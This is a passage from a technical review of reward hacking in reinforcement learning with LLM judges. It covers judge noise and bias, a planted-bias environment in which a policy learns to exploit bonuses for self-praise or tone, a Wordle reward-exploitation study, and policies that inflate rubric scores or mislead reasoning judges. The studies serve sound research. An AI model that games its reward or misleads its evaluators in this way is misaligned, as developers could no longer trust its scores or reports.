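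Some of their other choices address bias more directly. One reward has a judge label every sentence of a report as material, supporting or non-essential, which discourages padding. Another encourages flowing prose over bullets and tables. An earlier training stage used fixed pairs of better and worse answers, and they dropped pairs whose factuality scores differed by less than 0.10 because judge variability could explain such small gaps. Applied to scores between 0.8 and 0.9, that rule would discard nearly every pair. Their reinforcement learning has no such threshold. It also divides by the group's standard deviation and uses no KL penalty, so there is little to limit a bias that gets past the screening.

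Judge noise isn't always as large as in ArenaRL's example, but even a small amount can exceed the differences between scores in a narrow band. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge evaluated 10 fixed trajectories 10 times each, and its verdicts on rubric items agreed at a rate of 0.983. The rubrics averaged 6.6 items. If 0.983 is the chance that two verdicts on an item agree, the items count equally and the errors are independent, the noise in the share of items satisfied has a standard deviation of about 0.036. Scores spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.9 have a smaller standard deviation, 0.029.

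In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), by contrast, rubric scores varied more between agents' attempts at the same task than between judges scoring the same attempt. The average standard deviation was 8.7 points across attempts and 5.3 points across four judges. Some of the variation between judges comes from constant differences in leniency, which would cancel in training. But the attempts came from finished models working on hard tasks, where one would expect quality to vary widely.

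### A judge that repeats itself exactly

Re-scoring also misses errors caused by a judge's reaction to presentation. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* tested this with 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people. It produced 55 versions of each plan that changed the wording, layout or order of topics but kept the same itinerary, prices and satisfied requirements, so all of them deserved the same score. Three judges, set to pick their most likely output, scored the versions and scored each original plan five times.

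Gemini 3 Flash gave identical scores to identical inputs, so its re-scoring noise was zero. The Thomson estimator would have no noise to divide by, and any difference between answers would look like pure signal. Yet for good plans with eight travellers, scores across equivalent versions had a variance of 1.46, or a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. For one weekend trip for three people, changing only the order in which the travellers appeared in the plan moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to as much as 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has some re-scoring noise, gave the five orders scores between 3.5 and 8.3.

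Such errors make it more likely that an answer's advantage gets the wrong sign. In the paper's formula, used earlier in the worked example on self-praise, the chance of a correct sign depends on the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the judge's error, which corresponds to the square of the Thomson ratio. For a group of eight and an answer one standard deviation from the average, the chance is 78% when this variance ratio is 0.5, 86% at 1, 93% at 2 and 98% at 4. If the true quality of good eight-person plans had a standard deviation of one point, Gemini's error would make the ratio 0.68 and the chance about 81%.

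Most answers lie closer to the average than that. For an answer half a standard deviation away, a ratio of 1 gives only 70%. The formula also assumes independent, normally distributed errors, but the paper reports that real errors are correlated and systematically biased, and that training becomes unstable at ratios that should be safe.

With a judge like Gemini, an error may be a fixed bias rather than noise. If the judge gives higher scores whenever a plan starts with the traveller who has the tightest schedule, the policy can learn to start there. If the preferred order changes unpredictably from one trip to the next, the policy has no general rule to learn, and over many prompts the effect is much like noise. The variance across versions includes both kinds of error.

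For larger groups of travellers, the judge made larger errors on better plans. With eight travellers, the average variance in scores across equivalent versions was 0.25 for poor plans and 1.10 for medium and good ones. The paper suggests that this may be a floor effect, because poor plans scored around 3 however they were presented. A policy that improves from poor to good plans would then face more judge error just as its answers may be becoming more similar in quality. With two travellers, the pattern was reversed, and the average variance was 0.86 for poor plans and 0.59 for the others.

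Changes to whitespace, bullet style and emphasis affected scores less than changes to what the plan discussed first or how it explained a compromise. With eight travellers, the variances were 0.52 for formatting details and 0.93 for reversing the direction of an explanation, compared with 0.34 for exact repeats. Soumik's judges reacted strongly to markdown, but they compared two versions side by side, while these judges scored one plan at a time.

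The paper's main explanation is that the judge has to decide how much each person's wishes count, and the weights it uses vary slightly from call to call. This variation accounts for only 2% to 7% of the score variance in the paper's own data, though it can shift individual scores noticeably. Averaging many calls would remove the variation but keep the judge's average weighting. Suppose two travellers should count equally, but the judge gives the first an average weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Plan A satisfies them 9 and 3 out of 10, and plan B satisfies them 6 and 7. Plan B is better with equal weights, by 6.5 to 6.0, but the judge's average scores favour plan A, by 7.2 to 6.3.

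The results of a training experiment in the paper look more like this kind of stable error than like noise. GRPO with an overall judge score raised group utility, a measure of how well plans served everyone, from 6.17 to 6.50, but lowered a fairness score from 48.1 to 46.4. Two other judge formats, one with weighted dimensions and one with a checklist, lowered fairness by similar amounts. The paper attributes this to noisy rewards, but noise alone gives no reason to expect a drop in all three cases. A judge that consistently undervalued the hardest traveller to please would produce that pattern. Fixing the travellers' weights in advance, scoring each traveller separately and checking facts with tools raised group utility to 7.07 and fairness to 49.8.

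### When the scores tie

If a judge gives every answer in a group exactly the same score, such as 0.85, the group drops out of training, and neither the judge's biases nor its good judgment affects the policy. But if the judge gives most answers 0.85 and gives 0.86 to the ones that praise themselves, that small difference can teach the policy to praise its own answers.

A measure from *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) shows why these cases should be kept apart. It is the cosine between a group's advantages under a corrupted judge and under a clean one, and 100% means the update points in the right direction. For a group with real quality differences and a bias unrelated to quality, it is about $1/\sqrt{1+L^2}$, where $L$ is bias leverage. In the three noise-free cases of the self-praise example, it is 99.5%, 89% and 71%. It is zero by definition for a judge that gives identical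 scores, which leaves the policy unchanged. It also averages zero for a judge whose scores depend only on self-praise, but that judge trains the policy to praise itself.

The format of the judgment affects how often scores tie. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* trained small models on medical and scientific questions, with rewards based on rubric criteria. With five equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only six possible scores, so ties are common, while rating each criterion from 0 to 10 allows 51.

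A group can contain many ties and still produce an update. In the paper's example, six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Although 15 of the 28 pairs tie, the advantages are +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. The judge's scores don't rank the six good answers. The policy learns to avoid the bad one, whose low score is probably the most reliable information in the group.

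Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the share of completely uniform groups in seven. With GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger judge, ratings gave a better average test score than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, but with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct they did so in only three. The finer distinctions a weak judge makes on a rating scale may well mean little. Even GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate on individual criteria when it gave ratings, so the advantage of its ratings seems to come from producing more usable groups. Most of the differences were small, and the final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, belongs to the same model family as GPT-OSS-20B, which could have helped the policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge.

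Asking the judge about all criteria in one call had the reverse effect, making uniform groups more common in all eight combinations. The resulting policies outperformed those trained with separate calls in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

Adding a judge to a checker breaks ties too. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, train a planner, a model that writes out its reasoning for a second model. This second model, the executor, doesn't change during training and uses the reasoning to produce a program or an answer. The planner's reward is

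$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,s\,u ,$$

where $V$ is 1 if the result passes the checker and 0 otherwise, $s$ is a reward model's score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1, and $u$ is the *uplift*, the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it.

Suppose the executor never solves a problem alone but always solves it with any of the planner's eight attempts. If the reward came from the checker alone, the attempts would tie and the group would drop out. With the reward model included, $V$ and $u$ are both 1 for every attempt, so the reward is $0.5 + 0.5s$ and the ranking depends entirely on the reward model's score $s$. If these scores run from 0.80 to 0.90, the rewards run from 0.90 to 0.95, and dividing by the standard deviation makes these small gaps as large as those in a group with widely spread rewards. If the executor always solves the problem even without help, the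 uplift is zero and the reward model has no influence. Multiplying by uplift stops the planner from earning a bonus for elegant but useless reasoning, but the reward model's biases still determine the ranking among equally useful attempts.

Han and colleagues found that training with this reward beat training with the checker alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 52.3% to 54.9% on programming benchmarks and from 64.7% to 69.2% on mathematics. Tests and answer matching produced these figures, so judge bias can't have inflated them. The uplift term may explain much of the gain, since it measures real usefulness and was added to the reward together with the reward model's score.

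## A bias planted in the judge: when training finds it

In all the judged training runs so far, nobody knew exactly which features the judge overrated, or by how much. Wang and colleagues avoid this by planting the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), adds a fixed bonus to a judge's score for one chosen feature, and they record when the policy starts to exploit that bonus.

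The policy is Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives the clean reward. The same larger model also serves as the biased judge, which looks for the planted feature. The policy trains on the proxy reward, which has the additive form used earlier:

$$\text{proxy} = \text{clean} + \alpha f ,$$

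where $f$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the main runs $\alpha$ is 0.5, or half of full marks. An answer with the feature and a clean score of 0.4 therefore beats an answer without it that scores 0.8.

The clean reward is free only of the planted bias. If Qwen3.5-27B is also biased toward long answers, that bias affects both rewards. Two members of the team rescored answers from 24 evaluation steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. That difference is small enough for tracking averages over a run, but large for telling whether the answers in a group differ in quality by 0.1 or by 0.05.

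### How to date the start of exploitation

Wang and colleagues use two signals to identify when exploitation begins. The first is the gap between the average proxy reward and the average clean reward at a training step. With a bonus of 0.5, this gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so their three thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of answers.

The second signal is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature, as detected by simple text patterns. An answer counts as high-scoring if its proxy reward is at least 0.99, and the four thresholds for the share are 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The feature is overrepresented among these answers by construction, because an answer with it needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, while an answer without it has to be almost perfect.

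Both signals are averages over five steps. For each of the twelve pairs of thresholds, the candidate onset is the first step at which both signals reach their thresholds. The reported onset is the most common of the twelve candidates, and the earliest and latest candidates give its range. In practice, the onset is roughly the step at which a sixth to a quarter of all answers earn the bonus. The onset measures how far the feature has spread, which can change even when the bonus's effect on the ranking does not.

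Wang and colleagues planted four kinds of feature in each of two datasets, VerInstruct and HealthBench. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows instructions with checkable constraints, and HealthBench consists of medical conversations with rubrics.

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words related to "empower" | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 301 | 301–443 |
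| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |
| VerInstruct | Polite, reassuring tone | none | |
| HealthBench | Polite, reassuring tone | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Closing phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| HealthBench | Three-part structure | none | |

The bonus was the same in all eight settings, but the onset of exploitation ranged from step 68 to step 478 in six of them. In the other two, the policy never exploited the bonus, and the proxy and clean rewards stayed close together throughout.

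The onset dates are fairly reliable, except for the three-part structure on VerInstruct, which spread so gradually that its onset shifts by up to 142 steps depending on the thresholds used. To check that the features are recognisable, five of the researchers labelled 120 answers as showing no sign, a weak sign or a dominant use of the feature, without knowing which point in training each answer came from. Pairs of them agreed on the label 85% of the time on average.

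Ordinary runs have no clean reward for comparison, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language-model agent could date the onset of exploitation from the prompts, rubrics, answers and proxy scores alone. The best version was off by a total of 120 steps over the six exploited settings, and 82 of those came from the three-part structure. In an exploratory trial with a different model, the agent mostly compared the first checkpoint with the last, and dated the "empower" bias to step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116. A researcher who looks closely only at final checkpoints could make the same mistake and report that exploitation began much later than it did.

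### Features that accompany good answers

Wang and colleagues explain the differences in onset by how often each feature accompanies success early in training. They count an answer as successful if its clean reward is above 0.5, and calculate an *odds ratio* from the first 60 steps:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_s/(1-p_s)}{p_u/(1-p_u)} ,$$

where $p_s$ is the feature's share of the successful answers and $p_u$ its share of the unsuccessful ones. If the feature appears in 10% of successful answers and 12% of failures, the ratio is 0.81. A ratio above 1 means that the feature tends to accompany success. Wang and colleagues report that lower ratios go with later onsets. In their account, a policy that has to move away from good answers to find the bonus needs more training to find it.

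They measured the ratio again in two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and those figures give the explanation less support.

| Setting | Bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio, first 30 steps | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, closing phrase | 0.3 | 133 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| HealthBench, closing phrase | 0.5 | 91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench, closing phrase | 1.0 | 70 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
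| VerInstruct, three-part structure | 0.3 | 316 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| VerInstruct, three-part structure | 0.5 | 301 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct, three-part structure | 1.0 | 262 | 1.07 | 0.95 |

The closing phrase took off about 200 steps earlier than the three-part structure, even though its lower odds ratio over the first 30 steps, at every bonus, predicted a later onset. Over 60 steps, the odds ratios match the order of onset only at a bonus of 0.5. Within each setting, the 30-step ratio is higher when the onset is earlier, but the bonus is also larger, which is a simpler explanation for the earlier onset.

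The ratios in the table are also too close to 1 to matter much. If half the answers without the feature succeed, an odds ratio of 0.78 means that 44% of answers with it succeed. Even if each success were worth a full point, the feature would lower the average score by about 0.06 points through lost successes and add 0.5.

An odds ratio doesn't measure how common the feature is. If the feature appeared in 0.1% of successes and 0.12% of failures, the ratio would be 0.83, almost the same as for 10% and 12%. But the push from training is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the feature's share of answers, so it would be about ninety times weaker. Wang and colleagues use frequency to explain the two settings without exploitation. They suggest that a polite closing is rare in VerInstruct's tasks and a rigid structure is rare in answers to complex medical questions, and that much longer training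 might still have led the policy to both. Starting frequency could also account for much of the variation in the other six settings.

Wang and colleagues argue that once exploitation has begun, its speed depends on how easily the policy can produce the feature. In 300 trials, they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature. It produced the wording bias every time, the polite tone in 98.7% of trials and self-praise in 95%, but the three-part structure in only 66%. The structure was also the only feature that spread slowly once exploitation began. In the other exploited runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps.

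Qwen3-4B praised its own answers almost every time it was prompted to, but in the self-praise runs, which rewarded this behavior, it took more than 450 steps to do so regularly. The ability to produce a feature evidently doesn't ensure that the policy will produce it often enough for training to reinforce it.

### The effect of a larger bonus

The closing phrase reached a 20% share at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 93 with 0.5, and at step 80 with 1.0. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 brought this forward by 46 steps, and raising it to 1.0 brought it forward by only 13 more.

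GRPO's division by the standard deviation would produce a pattern like this. Suppose one answer in a group of eight has the phrase, its quality is average, and the clean scores have a spread of 0.2. The bonus raises that answer's score but also widens the spread of the group's scores. The answer's advantage is about 1.18, 1.69 and 2.26 for the three bonuses, and no bonus can raise it above 2.65. If the time to reach 20% is inversely proportional to the advantage, the 93 steps for the middle bonus imply 133 for the smallest and 69 for the largest. The actual figures, 139 and 80, are reasonably close. This rough calculation keeps the quality spread constant, so narrowing isn't needed to explain why the results differ between bonuses.

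The three-part structure behaved differently, in that a larger bonus didn't visibly change how fast it spread. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, its smoothed share reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. The structure may therefore have spread mostly for some other reason, such as the clean judge's tendency to score organised answers higher. A control run without a bonus would show how much of the increase happens anyway.

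Its onset still moved from step 316 to step 262 as the bonus grew, but the definition of onset could produce that shift by itself. The reward gap reaches 0.08 when 27% of answers earn a bonus of 0.3, or when only 8% earn a bonus of 1.0. Because the thresholds are the same for every bonus, a larger bonus leads to an earlier onset even if the feature spreads at the same pace.

### Narrowing or slow discovery

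Narrowing and slow discovery could each explain why a policy exploits a constant bias only after 460 steps. The answers may have become similar enough in quality for the bonus to decide the ranking, which is the narrowing account. If discovery was slow instead, the bonus was always large enough, but the policy rarely produced the feature that earned it, and each reinforcement made that feature only slightly more common.

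In CHERRL, the bonus was large enough for self-praise to win from the start, even while answers still varied widely in quality. Clean scores run from 0 to 1, so they vary most when half the answers score 0 and half score 1. Even then, an answer with a bonus of 0.5 beats one without it 75% of the time, because it loses only when its clean score is 0 and the other answer's is 1.

Comparing features on the same dataset supports the same conclusion. On HealthBench, the tone and self-praise runs used the same prompts, clean judge and bonus, so their answers should have varied about equally in quality at step 68, when the polite tone took off. Self-praise took off nearly 400 steps later. A narrowing shared by both runs can't explain this delay, but a difference in the two features' starting frequencies easily could.

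The sudden rise after a long flat stretch doesn't require a change in leverage either. Let $p$ be the share of answers with the feature, and suppose that the bonus $b$ and the quality spread stay constant. If every step multiplies the odds by the same factor, as in the simple update used earlier, the log-odds grow at a constant rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,b ,$$

where $c$ sets the speed. Under an ordinary policy gradient, in the simplest case where a single adjustable number determines the odds, the rate also depends on how common the feature already is:

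$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,b\,p(1-p) .$$

With a bonus of 0.5, the closing phrase's share rose from 20% to 40% in ten steps. If $c$ is set to match that pace, the time needed to reach 20% depends heavily on the starting share.

| Share at the start | Steps to reach 20%, constant growth of log-odds | Steps to reach 20%, ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 14 |
| 1% | 33 | 208 |
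| 0.1% | 56 | about 2,060 |

Under the second rule, a starting share of about 2% gives the 93 steps that the phrase took, and 2% is a plausible frequency for "feel free" at the end of medical advice. A feature that starts at 0.1% would appear unaffected by training throughout a 600-step run. Real training follows neither rule exactly, because the features share the network's weights with everything else and the optimizer rescales the updates. But under both rules, a feature's share changes little for a long time and then rises quickly, even though the judge and the differences in quality between answers stay the same.

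Narrowing could still have sped up the rise. When only one answer in a group of eight gets the bonus of 0.5, its advantage is about 1.28 at a quality spread of 0.3 and 2.26 at a spread of 0.1, so each appearance of the feature would count nearly twice as much at the narrower spread. This effect is small compared with the difference that starting frequency makes in the table.

Falling diversity can also make a bias harder for training to find. A feature present in 1% of samples appears in about 8% of groups of eight, and one present in 0.1% appears in fewer than 1% of groups. If training concentrates the policy on its usual way of answering before the feature becomes common, the feature may disappear from the samples, and then no bonus can reinforce it. The loss of diversity that is supposed to give a bias more weight may therefore also keep the policy from learning biases it hasn't yet found.

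Separating the two accounts would require recording the standard deviation of the clean reward within each group. The reward gap can't be used for this because it is an average over all the answers at a step. CHERRL's code is public, but the Hugging Face page for the paper by Wang and colleagues doesn't link to a dataset of training logs, so the measurement would probably require new runs. The paper's training experiments took about 2,000 hours of H100 GPU time in total.

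With those records, the most direct test would look only at groups in which exactly one answer has the feature and track that answer's average advantage over training. If discovery is the whole explanation, this average stays about level while such groups become more common. If narrowing matters, the average rises as the clean spread falls, before the feature becomes common. Without the restriction to one such answer per group, the feature's own growth would also change the advantages.

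A further experiment could train a policy on the clean reward alone, save an early and a late checkpoint, and use a little supervised training to bring self-praise to the same share in both, say 5%, before switching on the bonus. If self-praise then increases faster from the late checkpoint, slow discovery can't be the reason, because both checkpoints started with self-praise at the same frequency. The late checkpoint would also have lower entropy, which affects how fast a policy can change, so the experiment would still need to measure the clean spread.

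The bonus should also be much smaller than CHERRL's, which range from 0.3 to 1.0. With a bonus of 0.05 and normally distributed quality, an answer with the feature wins 55% of comparisons when the quality spread is 0.3 and 76% when it is 0.05. With bonuses around this size, narrowing could turn a harmless bias into a decisive one.

### Seven attempts in Wordle

A small experiment with the word game Wordle included rewards that were only slightly exploitable. A Wordle player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, a green tile marks a correct letter in the right place and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, first on examples from a scripted solver and then with GRPO on rewards based on the tile colours. The experiment had no judge,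 but its reward had a similar fault, since a player could earn points for coloured tiles without trying to finish the game.

The study called a run exploitative if the colour score rose while a graded measure of success fell. The graded measure gives more credit for solving the game in fewer turns. None of the seven runs was exploitative by this definition.

| Run | Tile values | Score for a game | Estimated gain from exploiting | Games solved, before and after |
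|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Green worth twice yellow | Average per turn | 0.03 | – |
| 3 | Green and yellow equal | Average per turn | – | 57.5% → 66.5% |
| 4 | Yellow worth more | Average per turn | 0.04 | 57.5% → 68.0% |
| 5 | Green worth twice yellow | Sum over turns | at most 0.77 | 57.5% → 63.5% |
| 6 | Yellow worth more | Sum over turns | 1.2 | 60.5% → 58.0% |
| 7 | As in run 6, without a KL penalty | Sum over turns | 1.2 | 60.5% → 60.5% |

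The bias seems to have had little influence in the average-per-turn runs. Collecting tiles scored only 0.03 or 0.04 more than playing well, and in runs 3 and 4 the policy raised its score by playing better. This matches the arithmetic for cases where real differences in play affect the score more than the bias does. But the study didn't vary the spread in quality, so it can't show that the policy would have learned to collect tiles instead if the games had been more alike. Entropy didn't reliably fall in this setting either, and it rose in early attempts to train the model directly with GRPO, without the scripted solver's examples.

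Low leverage can't explain runs 6 and 7. Adding up the points over all turns rewards a player for delaying the solution, and an effective tile collector could earn 3.2 to 3.4 points per game while a fast solver earned about 2.0. Across 200 games played by the initial policy, the correlation between length and reward was 0.47, and six-turn games earned an average of 2.00 points, compared with 1.06 for two-turn games. The policy was already sampling longer games and earning more for them, which counts against slow discovery as a complete explanation.

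However, the correlation may overstate the signal GRPO could learn from. Each training group consisted of eight games with the same secret word, so any part of the correlation caused by hard words making games longer cancels out within a group.

In run 6, the policy seemed to find the exploit and then lose it. Between groups 60 and 80, the average game lengthened to 5.38 and then 6.00 turns, but by group 100 it had fallen to 3.75. Apart from rounding, all three averages are multiples of one eighth, as they would be if each came from a single group of eight games. If so, one difficult word could have produced the 6.00 and one easy word the 3.75, and the policy may never have changed its strategy.

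Run 7 removed the KL penalty to test whether it had been holding the policy back, but the policy still didn't exploit the reward. Graded success fell slightly in both runs, from 0.297 to 0.287 in run 6 and to 0.278 in run 7, but the colour score didn't rise. Differences of this size mean little here. Later in the same study, an apparent fall of 0.051 nearly disappeared when the author repeated the training and tested the policies on identical secret words.

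The runs were also short, at only 800 games each (100 groups of eight), while self-praise in CHERRL took more than 450 steps to become common. With one small model and a single random seed, seven failures are weak evidence that a policy would resist the flaw in longer training.

The model could learn the exploit when shown how. Supervised training on examples from a scripted tile collector produced four exploitative policies. One raised the colour score from 0.390 to 0.527 and solved 64.5% of games, compared with 53.0% for the starting model. But it took longer to solve them, and graded success fell from 0.245 to 0.207. A developer who checked only the share of games solved would have mistaken this policy for an improvement.

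Three of these policies also give some support to the discovery account. About 15% of the words they chose were words that a policy trained to solve the game almost never played, compared with at most 5% for the harmless policies tested. GRPO could easily sample longer games, but the full exploit included guesses that the policy would seldom have tried on its own.

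## Training against rubric and preference judges: how exploitation changes over a run

The CHERRL team planted a flaw in the judge, so they knew which one to watch. An ordinary judge has flaws that nobody has listed, so researchers usually rescore the policy's answers with a better judge and look for disagreement. Several recent studies do this at intervals during training. They show that exploitation grows, but few also record how varied the answers are, and none reports the spread in quality within a group.

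### Growing exploitation under a weak verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, and a language model called the *verifier* decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B. On the answers the model gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

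The panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also rescored the policy during training. Its reward gave credit for a criterion only if all three models judged that the response met it. As a further check, GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies on HealthBench.

| Step | Panel reward, medical, weak verifier | Panel reward, science, weak verifier | HealthBench, weak verifier | HealthBench, strong verifier |
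|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 0.307 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 150 | 0.358 | 0.339 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.343 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 400 | 0.365 | 0.347 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

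The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising until the end of training or very near it, but the panel's scores levelled off around step 250. Under the weak verifier, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25%, but their published scores imply 19%. Under the strong verifier, the HealthBench score rose until step 350 and then held roughly steady.

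Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation directly by checking, every 25 steps, the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Medical runs with larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) also started near 39% under the weak verifier and rose by about 25 percentage points.

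Some of the measured exploitation is ordinary grading error. Before training began, GPT-OSS-120B, as a judge, wrongly credited 4.8% of all medical criteria. If the answers really met 30% of the criteria, about 15% of its credits would already have been wrong, so its exploitation rate of 15% to 21% may reflect little actual exploitation.

The rate can also rise while the number of wrong credits falls. If the verifier newly credits 100 criteria in one interval and the panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%. If it later newly credits only 40 and the panel rejects 26, the rate is 65%. The rate rises because real improvements fall faster than errors, from 61 to 14.

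A narrowing spread in quality would produce a similar rise in exploitation. If the exploitation rate behaves like the bias's share of the immediate rise in reward, $L^2/(1+L^2)$, a rise from 39% to 65% means that leverage $L$ grew by a factor of 1.7. A 41% fall in quality spread would be enough to cause that growth.

But the same fall under GPT-OSS-120B would have raised a rate of 18% to about 39%, and the rate in that run stayed flat. The two medical runs used the same prompts, starting model and settings. Either the spread in quality narrowed much more under the weak verifier, or something else raised the rate. Mahmoud and colleagues report no measure of entropy, diversity or within-group spread that could show which happened, and they trained with only one random seed per setting.

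The policy was also well below the best score it could reach. When the prompt included the rubric, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions, about twice the best score of the weak-verifier run. Without seeing the rubric, though, the model may rarely have produced answers that good.

Slow discovery of exploits, the likelier explanation for late exploitation in Wang and colleagues' CHERRL runs, doesn't fit especially well here either. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the verifier wrongly gave credit. In 36% the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement, in 35% it credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted related content that didn't meet the criterion. These proportions barely changed during training, and a new trick would probably have shifted them.

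The study also describes a warning signal that needs no outside judge. It samples answers from the policy with the rubric in the prompt, then measures the probability the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. In the weak-verifier runs, this probability stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's scores. The signal compares the policy's behavior under two prompts, so it doesn't measure how varied the answers to a single prompt are.

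### What better judges leave unsolved

GPT-OSS-120B applied the rubrics much more accurately, but the medical policy it trained still had serious faults that the rubric did not capture. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

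Criteria that reward including something carried 90% of the rubric weight, and those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 9%. Adding material was therefore the easiest way to raise the score, and answers grew to 2.8 times their original length. A bonus for extra paragraphs has the same leverage whether it comes from the judge or from the rubric.

However, the comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral, because its instructions included a conciseness rating and a rule that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench questions, where the rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the training-style questions.

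Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold-standard judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models, on these scores. Some smaller judges scored answers immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned to do this by imitating GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge then supplied the reward for GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps.

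| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | kept rising |

Judges' agreement with the gold standard, measured as Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance) multiplied by 100, poorly predicted how severely policies would exploit them. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold standard better than the 4B reasoning judge, but policies trained on the 14B judge's scores exploited it severely. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak. A KL penalty did not prevent the decline.

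Policies trained against reasoning judges improved less than their scores indicated. Their gold-standard scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then jumped. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from the most successful policy and found that it consistently scored well by misleading the judge. The gold-standard judge had the same flaw, so exploitation raised its scores too. The policy also misled GPT-4.1 on a public creative writing benchmark, where it beat the baseline system about 90% of the time.

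The reward spread within groups very probably shrank in these runs, although the study doesn't report it. Most policies trained on judges without reasoning eventually averaged close to 9, the highest possible score, which leaves little room for scores to differ. Each reward was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, so two answers that would both get a 9 could receive 8.97 and 8.99. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would then enlarge that gap.

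In that setting, a small bias could decide the ranking. But the study has no measure of entropy or diversity, and the repeated strategy appeared late in training. Converging on the exploit may have reduced the policy's variety, rather than reduced variety making the exploit possible.

### Diversity measured beside exploitation

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) addresses the question more directly because it records diversity and repetition together with the training reward and scores from two outside judges. The policies are about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Training mostly used PPO, with rewards from a learned reward model. By default, the outside judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which rated helpfulness from 1 to 10.

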